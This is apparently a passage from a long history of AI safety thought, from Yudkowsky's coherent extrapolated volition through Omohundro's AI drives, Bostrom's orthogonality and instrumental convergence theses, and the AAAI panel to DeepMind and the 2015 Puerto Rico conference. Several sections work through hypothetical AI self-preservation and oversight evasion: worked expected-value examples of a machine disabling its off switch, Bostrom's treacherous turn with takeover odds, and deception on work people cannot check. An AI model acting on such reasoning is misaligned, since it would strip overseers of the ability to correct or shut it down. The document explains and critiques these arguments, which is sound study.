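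Within two days, Yudkowsky noticed that his proposal had confused the question of how an AI should first find out what humanity wants with the question of what sort of world would be pleasant to live in afterwards. He left the confused passage in and added a note saying that the essay was "already obsolete". He also insisted that choosing a goal was easier than finding a way of specifying goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI whose goal was set by a reward button, which users pressed when the AI pleased them, might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

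The main difficulty with the goal itself is that nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge, and the answer may depend on how the programmers define "knew more" or "the people they wished to be". Different definitions might lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standards. Choosing the definitions would then give the programmers the extra influence that the plan was meant to deny them.

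Yudkowsky later took this up in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He wrote that where people's wishes disagree, as with pizza toppings, the AI should leave people alone. If their wishes seem to agree on nothing, not even on staying alive, the programmers have probably chosen a bad definition and should rethink it. But he warned against trying a dozen definitions until one looks right, because that one may only be the first whose flaws are all hidden.

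A note he added in 2023 shows how a reasonable-looking rule can fail. Bostrom had suggested settling conflicts between moral views by a kind of parliamentary bargaining, in which a randomly chosen member decides if the talks break down. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what would happen if 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Give a good future a value of 1, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If the other 99 per cent would all choose a good future, an ordinary person who lets the talks break down can expect

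(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the majority would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise that they won't be hurt. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to carry out the plan.

By then he no longer recommended it for a first attempt. On Arbital he called it a possible goal for a project's second AI, after a more limited machine had removed the immediate danger. In MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, he considered it far out of reach for a first attempt. Like Good's idea of asking an ultraintelligent machine to settle ethics, it requires a machine that people can already trust to carry out a very complicated request.

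### Joy, Bostrom and existential risk

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger public with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired magazine published in April 2000. Joy had read Moravec and talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the Singularity. Joy was alarmed by robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, and because these technologies required mainly knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large factories. He urged people to give up some lines of research.

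Joy's fame made the subject harder to dismiss, but his remedy, like Weizenbaum's, gave engineers nothing to build. Yudkowsky opposed it. In a policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support for particular projects with a plus sign.

Bostrom's concept of existential risk covered all of these dangers. In a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had started, he defined it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, for instance under a world government that nobody can remove. His list of existential risks included nuclear war, engineered diseases and a badly programmed superintelligence.

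He argued that people could not handle these risks in the usual way, by waiting for an accident and learning from it. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total risk below 25 per cent. He reached that figure by judgement, without calculation. This is the main weakness of the approach, because even a tiny guessed probability can seem to outweigh everything else when the whole future is at stake.

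The astronomer Martin Rees accepted the concept but doubted the Singularity. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation only an even chance of getting through the century without a severe setback. Yet he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden quotes him.

In 2005 Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks and other large questions about the future. Work on Friendly AI, however, continued outside universities.

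### Donors, summits and LessWrong

Donations funded the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, offered $100,000 in 2006 to match other donations, and in 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. These sums were small compared with the $600 million that DARPA had planned for its Strategic Computing Initiative, but they could pay a few people to do research with no foreseeable product.

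The Institute also held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, the first at Stanford. Many speakers were enthusiastic about advanced AI, and the meetings helped them too. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became an early investor in their new company, DeepMind.

Yudkowsky found most of his readers through blogs. In 2006 he began writing with Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, and for about two years he posted almost daily on reasoning, probability, morality and AI. He had concluded that people could not think well about Friendly AI until they had learned to notice their own mistakes, and he used himself at seventeen as an example. These essays became the core of LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. Its readers did not simply repeat his views. In the site's 2011 survey, which about 1,090 people answered, slightly more chose an engineered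 pandemic than unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most.

At the end of 2012 the Institute sold its name and the summit to Singularity University, a company that taught courses on new technology. Soon afterwards the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concentrated on mathematics and left most of the community building to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

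### Working without peer review

Yudkowsky's donors let him announce in 2002 that he intended to build a general AI, did not know how, and would write no code until he found out. A young academic could hardly have done the same. He could also publish unfinished ideas, disown them two days later, and argue at length with people he would never have met at a conference. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects one such argument from 2008, in which Hanson, an economics professor, and Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spent weeks debating how fast AI would improve.

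But no editor made either side answer objections. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognising happiness would not be fooled by molecular pictures, and accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard by remarking that nobody has to pass a test before talking about AI morality, which was equally true of Yudkowsky himself.

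The isolation also kept Friendly AI apart from useful academic work. Ng and Russell published their methods for inferring goals from behaviour a year before *Creating Friendly AI*, but the two lines of research had little contact for about a decade. Yudkowsky's private vocabulary added to the separation, since few AI researchers would read hundreds of pages to learn what "external reference semantics" meant.

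Some of the sharpest criticism of Yudkowsky came from his own readers. Commenting on his 2008 essay about his folly, Legg wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious project was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that it was a good place to arrive. Both had a point, but Yudkowsky had no way to make other developers wait. A harsher commenter wrote that Yudkowsky held a position "that is never put to the test", which was fair as long as the Institute produced neither programs nor theorems.

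In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who assessed charities at GiveWell, made a similar case on LessWrong itself and recommended against giving money to the Institute. He wrote that it had few impressive endorsements and did too little to show outsiders, or its own staff, whether its ideas were any good. The post became one of the most popular on the site, and the Institute's director accepted much of his criticism of its management.

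Karnofsky met the staff again in October 2013 to discuss their plans. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told him that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would find people who could map out the theoretical problems, raise money to pay them, and hold research workshops. Yudkowsky's own next task was to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

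## Why would a machine with a harmless goal be dangerous?

In 2001 Yudkowsky explained why an AI with fixed goals would stop its programmers from changing them, but his explanation was part of a book-length document that few AI researchers read. Between about 2005 and 2014, several researchers and philosophers made the case for danger in short, general arguments whose premises a critic could dispute one at a time. They concluded that a machine could be dangerous even if it was neither conscious nor malicious and its goal was as harmless as winning at chess.

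### A name for general AI

These arguments were about machines that could do many different things, unlike the chess and checkers programs of the time. In 1997 the researcher Mark Gubrud had called such machines "artificial general intelligence" in an article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

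The name caught on only after other people thought of it again. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to Kurzweil's term "strong AI", which implied that existing programs were weak. He learned of Gubrud's article a few years later.

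Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) why generality matters for safety. A toaster's designer can picture what will happen when someone puts in bread, but a cloth may catch fire because the designer did not plan for it. A general machine would meet thousands of situations its designers had not planned for, so they could not list the right behaviour for each one. They would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences and then check what the machine was trying to do.

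### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and decided that what most of them had in common was an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

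The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The other terms are:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter included every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
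- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that we multiply reward by weight for each environment and add up the results.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and another with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the other, while agent B's is 0.4 in the simple environment and 1 in the other.

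A: (0.8 × 1/8) + (0.2 × 1/32) = 0.106

B: (0.4 × 1/8) + (1 × 1/32) = 0.081

A is more intelligent by this measure, although B has the better plain average.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they considered it part of intelligence to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

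The appeal to Occam's razor is the most disputed part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal. A preference for simple explanations in effect assumes that the world is simple, so it may mislead an agent in a complicated one. The measure also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

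Legg and Hutter let the environment determine what earns a reward and put no limit on what that might be. A medical program could earn reward when patients recover in one environment, and when they die in another that is otherwise identical. A capable learner would do well in both, and both results would raise its score. This matters for the later argument about danger because the formula measures how well an agent achieves its goal, whatever that is, and gives no guidance on what the goal should be.

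### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought he could predict a good deal about an intelligent machine without knowing its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on AGI. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. In the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro answered that even a chess robot would be dangerous without very careful design. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

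Omohundro derived all this from a robot's goal of playing chess. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it would try to improve itself. If its goal changed, its future self might play less chess, so it would protect the goal. It would also have uses for more computers and money. A later version of the argument, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), suggests that the robot might buy chess books and hire tutors.

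The case of the off switch is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose an office machine values only finished tasks. It has 1,000 tasks ahead of it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes any of them. It could disable the switch in the time it takes to do 10 tasks. The machine compares how many tasks it can expect to finish:

Leave the switch alone: (0.8 × 1,000) + (0.2 × 0) = 800

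Disable the switch: 1,000 − 10 = 990

So it disables the switch, though it would happily let the operators switch it off if that led to more finished tasks.

The machine gains by disabling the switch only if the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the number of tasks it has left, is greater than the number of tasks it would lose by doing so. With 40 tasks left and a 1 in 5 chance of a shutdown, it would expect to lose 8 tasks to a shutdown and 10 to disabling the switch, so it would leave the switch alone. With a million tasks left, even a 1 in 50,000 chance of a shutdown would mean an expected loss of 20 tasks, so it would disable the switch.

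The designers could subtract 500 tasks from the machine's score if it touched the switch. It would then leave the switch alone, but it would still gain by keeping the operators out of the room. Omohundro expected this kind of trouble with any barrier between an intelligent machine and its goal, because the machine would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. Russell and his colleagues later used the off-switch game to study a different remedy, making the machine unsure of what its operators want.

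Omohundro was surprised by how angry the argument made people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while members of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

### Bostrom's two theses

An optimist could reply to Omohundro that a really intelligent machine would see that chess is not worth stealing for and choose a better goal. Yudkowsky had believed something like this as a teenager, and Bostrom had objected on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the objection into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

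Bostrom's examples of final goals were counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He allowed exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

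Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would be motivated to act on it. Bostrom answered that, even if they are right, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand morality fully. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom pointed out that the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wanted.

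This makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, but the thesis only covers which minds are possible, and an engineer needs to know which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom made a separate claim about that, which was that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis refined Omohundro's idea of drives. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental convergence*, a page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the idea with a huge alien structure full of pipes and superconducting cables. Someone who found it could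 guess that intelligent beings had built it, even without knowing its purpose, because moving materials and power is useful for making almost anything.

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He wrote that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because it saves them trouble with their other aims. He also added qualifications missing from Omohundro's talk. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as the others have the same goal. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever itself. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the young sea squirt, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

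A machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous if it kept acquiring resources to make sure it had achieved that goal. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it calculates a 99.9 per cent chance that it has succeeded. Another round of checks would raise that to 99.99 per cent. If it has no penalty for using resources, it should run the checks, then look for more computers to check again. Even a small penalty would eventually stop it, so its designers would need to include one.

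### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The two theses describe what an agent would have reason to do. Whether it could do it depends on how capable machines become, which was the subject of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and he thought it a shame that academics had left Good's argument to internet forums and popular books. He divided it into three premises:

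1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If so, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step fails if something, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers was more cautious about dates than most enthusiasts. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

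His second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use an easily improved method, such as a learning program, a better machine should soon follow. He gave biological reproduction as an example of a method that already produces human-level intelligence but is hard to extend, because getting better at reproducing does not make the children more intelligent. A perfect copy of a human brain would have the same limitation, although it might run on faster hardware. The third premise is Good's explosion, which requires that the returns to self-improvement not fall too far.

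Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, combined rapid growth with his two theses. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, later reconstructed the book's central argument as a set of explicit premises. Slightly expanded, it looks like this:

1. Premise: machines may become superintelligent through an intelligence explosion.
2. Premise: the first superintelligence could bring the Earth's resources, including people, under its control.
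3. Premise: its intelligence would not determine its final goals (orthogonality).
4. Premise: with almost any final goal, it would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering (instrumental convergence).
5. Premise: its makers could easily give it a goal that differs from what they want, and might not find out in time.
6. Conclusion: existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

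"Default" here means what happens unless someone prevents it. Bostrom was not forecasting a catastrophe, and he spent much of the book on ways to avoid one. Betz takes the catastrophe to mean the extinction of human civilisation, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broader.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Talk of an intelligence explosion suggests that intelligence is a single quantity that can go up, though a person may be good at mathematics and bad at judging character. Psychologists who believe in a general factor of intelligence get their evidence from people, and abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk about them.

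Chalmers's published paper defines them using a measure of intelligence that he assumes to exist. He then shows how to manage without this measure. He needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers. Any other ability that rises with programming will then grow too.

This reply shifts the dispute to which abilities rise together. Chalmers thought growth in one ability would more plausibly bring the ability to do science than the ability to be happy. Bostrom's argument depends on the abilities a machine would need to get its way against human opposition, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. A machine could be poor at many other things and still be dangerous. But a machine that programs brilliantly might stay naive about people, so growth in one ability does not establish that it could take control.

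### Do real systems maximise a fixed goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly reasoned about agents that compare possible futures and choose the best by a fixed standard. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess positions it searches. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could choose only among legal moves. Guarding its power supply was not one of them, so it would not have resisted being switched off, however well it played.

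The objection is right about programs like Samuel's, and Omohundro invited it by using chess as his example. But his claim was about machines powerful enough to model the effects of their actions on the world, including on themselves. He expected such machines to become consistent maximisers because inconsistent ones waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a place it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started, $30 poorer. A machine that could examine its own design would have reason to remove such a flaw.

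Bostrom thought this gave an agent only a weak reason to make its preferences consistent, since it loses little from inconsistencies that nobody is around to exploit. Consistency also doesn't require an agent to care about the distant future. A machine whose only goal is to finish a report within the hour can have consistent preferences and very little to gain from disabling its off switch, as the office machine with 40 tasks showed.

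The LessWrong discussion *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* suggests that companies will want agents with limited powers, because they don't want a malfunctioning one to destroy all their data. At around the human level, a coding agent whose only goal is the quality of its code should work just as well. According to the same discussion, this protection is likely to weaken as AI approaches superintelligence and people give it more authority and broader tasks.

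In November 2025, Eric Drexler, whose ideas about confining AI were attacked by Vinge in 1993, questioned this argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). He argues that people's intuitions about intelligence are shaped by the intelligences they have known so far, which all came from biological evolution. Because AI has a different origin, he thinks people should change what they expect of it by default. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have an animal's survival instinct. But Omohundro never relied on such an instinct, since his robot protects itself only in order to play chess. Drexler's point counts against Omohundro's argument if it means that AI systems will have no lasting goals of their own. If an AI does have such a goal, the calculation about the off switch applies wherever the goal came from.

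A machine may also change its own goal because doing so is useful. On his blog, Haggstrom (2020) introduced a paper in which an AGI alters its goals to make deals. In the paper's opening story, a machine that wants only paperclips has frightened its programmers. It considers promising to look after them, but it foresees that it would break the promise, so it has to change what it wants in order to be believed. Omohundro and Bostrom had both listed such commitments as exceptions to goal protection. If such changes were common, competing AIs might end up with similar goals, contrary to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. The abstract adds that none of this weakens the case for concern, which makes sense because a machine that becomes good at bargaining, threats and blackmail is not necessarily kinder.

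### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

If AI improves over decades, people can find a fault in one machine and correct it before they build a much stronger one. Most technology has become safer this way. Bostrom's argument is most alarming if the first superintelligence arrives so quickly that nobody else has anything comparable.

The legal scholar Peter Salib has used instrumental convergence itself to argue that AI may improve more slowly than people fear. An AI that improves itself may create something that no longer needs the original. *AI will not want to self-improve* (2023), an early version of Salib's paper, argues that improved AIs threaten their originals just as AIs smarter than humans threaten humans, so AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. The published version, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), adds that if this is right, regulators should pay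 more attention to other risks from AI.

The argument works best for a machine that can't be sure its successor will share its goals. Omohundro recognized this danger and expected machines to study themselves carefully before changing anything. A machine that could reliably pass on its goals would have much less reason to avoid improving itself, especially if, as Bostrom suggested, it cared more about the survival of its goals than about its own. People can also improve a machine that doesn't try to improve itself.

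Bostrom's main reply to hopes of gradual correction is what he called the treacherous turn. A weak machine with the wrong goal may behave well because it needs people's trust, and stop when it no longer does. Suppose the machine values useful service at 10, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed one at 0 because people would shut it down. With a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of 5, so the machine serves. At 50 per cent, the expected value is 50, so it attempts a takeover. Its goal has not changed, so years of good behaviour would have given its makers very little evidence of what that goal was.

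But the machine in this story has to understand its position and hide its intentions well from the beginning. If growth is gradual, people will build many weaker machines first, and some of those will probably misjudge their chances or conceal their plans badly. Researchers could learn from these failures if they looked for them and were willing to delay the next machine. Gradual growth therefore makes Bostrom's scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out.

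Another criticism is that writers pay too little attention to what a machine would need to take control. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one supposed that an AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

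The complaint about consciousness does not apply to Omohundro's or Bostrom's arguments, which do not depend on machines being conscious, and the review left out books, including *Superintelligence*. The complaint about infrastructure is more serious for them, because a machine trying to control the Earth's resources has to start with computers that people own, power and repair. Bostrom's premise about control assumes that superior planning would overcome that dependence, and this premise is much harder to support by reasoning about goals alone.

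### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

Bostrom argues that a machine might understand a request and still carry it out in a harmful way. This answers many people's first reaction to the paperclip story, that no machine could be clever enough to take over the world and stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of pleasing its sponsor and finds that it can do this best by turning him into "a grinning idiot". The AI may know that he would not have wanted this, but its goal is to please him, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only as far as they help or hinder that. In the same way, a tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislators meant.

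This answers the objection as people usually state it, because a machine can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it. A better version of the objection is that designers could give the machine the goal of doing what people mean and rely on it to work out what that is, instead of writing a definition of pleasure into the program. Yudkowsky tried something similar with Friendly AI in 2001, when no program could interpret ordinary requests. Language models now interpret such requests well, so designers no longer have to spell out every human concept.

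Even if a machine understands what people mean, they still have to make it act on that understanding. If they train it by rewarding answers they like, a machine that tries to do what they mean and one that only tries to win their approval may earn the same reward on every task they can check. The two would behave differently on work people can't check, such as a program too long for anyone to read. On that work, a better understanding of people would also help the second machine deceive them.

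## How did AI researchers come to accept safety as a subject?

In 2007 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading professional body for AI researchers, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Horvitz had been friendly with Good, who liked to call his own ideas "partly baked", and he saw people outside the field studying one of those ideas with reverence. AAAI had until then paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI, as Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, an article in The New Yorker. Horvitz asked a panel of leading researchers whether they could do anything in advance about a bad outcome, even one they considered unlikely. Most of them concluded that there was little to worry about. Six years later at least eight of the panel's 25 members signed a public letter calling for research to make AI safe.

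### The AAAI panel

Horvitz led the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists several members who had already worked on safe agents or on how machines might learn goals: Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe, Andrew Ng, and Diana Spears, who had published her work on learning agents as Diana Gordon. The list does not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. The members talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

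*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. The chairs also contrasted biologists, who had paused some of their experiments soon after learning to alter genes, with AI researchers, who openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

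The panel still recommended a good deal of research, including work on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, so that there would be fewer surprises. Some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could judge how likely or dangerous one was. The other two groups dealt with nearer problems, such as privacy, legal liability, machines that appear to have feelings, and malicious software that could learn about its victims. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, which was part of what Bainbridge had found missing from automated factories.

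Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists should share their reasons for feeling comfortable, but their interim report did not give those reasons. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was less comfortable than most. He told Khatchadourian that it would be hubris to claim to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years. Selman recalled a general attitude that the subject was interesting but academic, because none of it was going to happen.

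### The name "AI safety"

The subject still had no agreed name. People who worked on it usually called it machine ethics or Friendly AI, and each name was tied to a particular approach. Roman Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form, "AI Safety", in 2010, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). He acknowledged in the paper that M. Rodd had used "Safe AI" in a title in 1995, and that someone might have used his own phrase informally before he did.

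The name "AI safety" was useful because researchers could adopt it without accepting Yudkowsky's theories or the view that machines need morals. A researcher worried about superintelligence and one worried about driverless cars could both say they worked on AI safety, which made them seem to agree more than they did. Yampolskiy estimated that only about 100 people in the world worked on AI safety full-time in 2016, compared with about 10,000 working on AI.

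### What deep learning changed

About five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, according to Selman in the talk slides *Intelligence Explosion*. He thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply information about the programs' surroundings. Even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a driverless race across the desert in 2005, was what Selman called "blind". Once a machine could recognise objects, engineers could connect it to all the earlier work on planning.

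The clearest evidence of progress came from an annual contest in which programs identified what was in a photograph. They trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each new picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with eight layers of adjustable connections. It was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, and the next best entry 26.2 per cent. By 2015 Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for people on the same test.

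These results weakened two reasons for thinking that people had plenty of time, though they did not show that machines were dangerous. One reason was that experts would see important advances coming. The central ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, and Selman pointed out that many researchers had given up on them. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand the images, though he allowed that human intelligence might be the same sort of thing.

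The other reason was Samuel's belief that people would have to understand thinking before they could build machines that could think. But neural networks improved mainly because they had far more data and computing power, without a new theory of vision.

DeepMind took this further by combining deep learning with reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010 to build general AI. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

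In 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. For each possible move, its network estimated how many points the program would earn from then on. Suppose it estimates that moving left will earn 4 more points. The program moves left, scores 1 point, and now estimates that its best next move will earn another 5. The first estimate should have been about 6, so the program adjusts the network's connections to raise it. Samuel's checkers program had learned from the same kind of mismatch in 1959, but Samuel had to supply a list of features to look at, whereas DeepMind's network found its own.

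The program beat all earlier methods at six of the seven games and played three of them better than a human expert. In a boxing game it learned to pin down its opponent and hit him repeatedly. It played very badly at games that required long-range planning, and it was far less capable than the machines Omohundro and Bostrom had described. But until then, a general learner that tried only to maximize a number had existed mainly in their arguments, and now researchers could watch a simple one in action.

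Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about half a billion dollars. The founders insisted that Google never use their work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to general AI. These were unusual demands for a start-up, and they showed that people building the technology shared some of the worry. Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so nobody outside could tell what the board did, which makes it hard to judge as a safeguard.

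### Respected advocates

AI researchers took up the problem of control partly because people with scientific reputations were telling them to. Progress in AI can't be the whole explanation, since AI had also boomed in the 1980s, with plenty of money, and researchers had not taken up the problem then.

In May 2014 Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent, a British newspaper. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind into a computer, to argue that people should not dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They argued that humanity would prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet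 only a few small non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the arrival of AI.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said the argument was really about religion.

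Hawking and Musk could get the public's attention, but neither was an expert on AI, and their fame probably annoyed some researchers as much as it persuaded others. Russell was harder to dismiss because many AI researchers had learned the subject from his textbook.

### The Puerto Rico letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, newly founded by Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, brought the two sides together in Puerto Rico. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The meeting was closed to the press. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fist fights, but by the time Bostrom spoke, people were ready to listen to one another.

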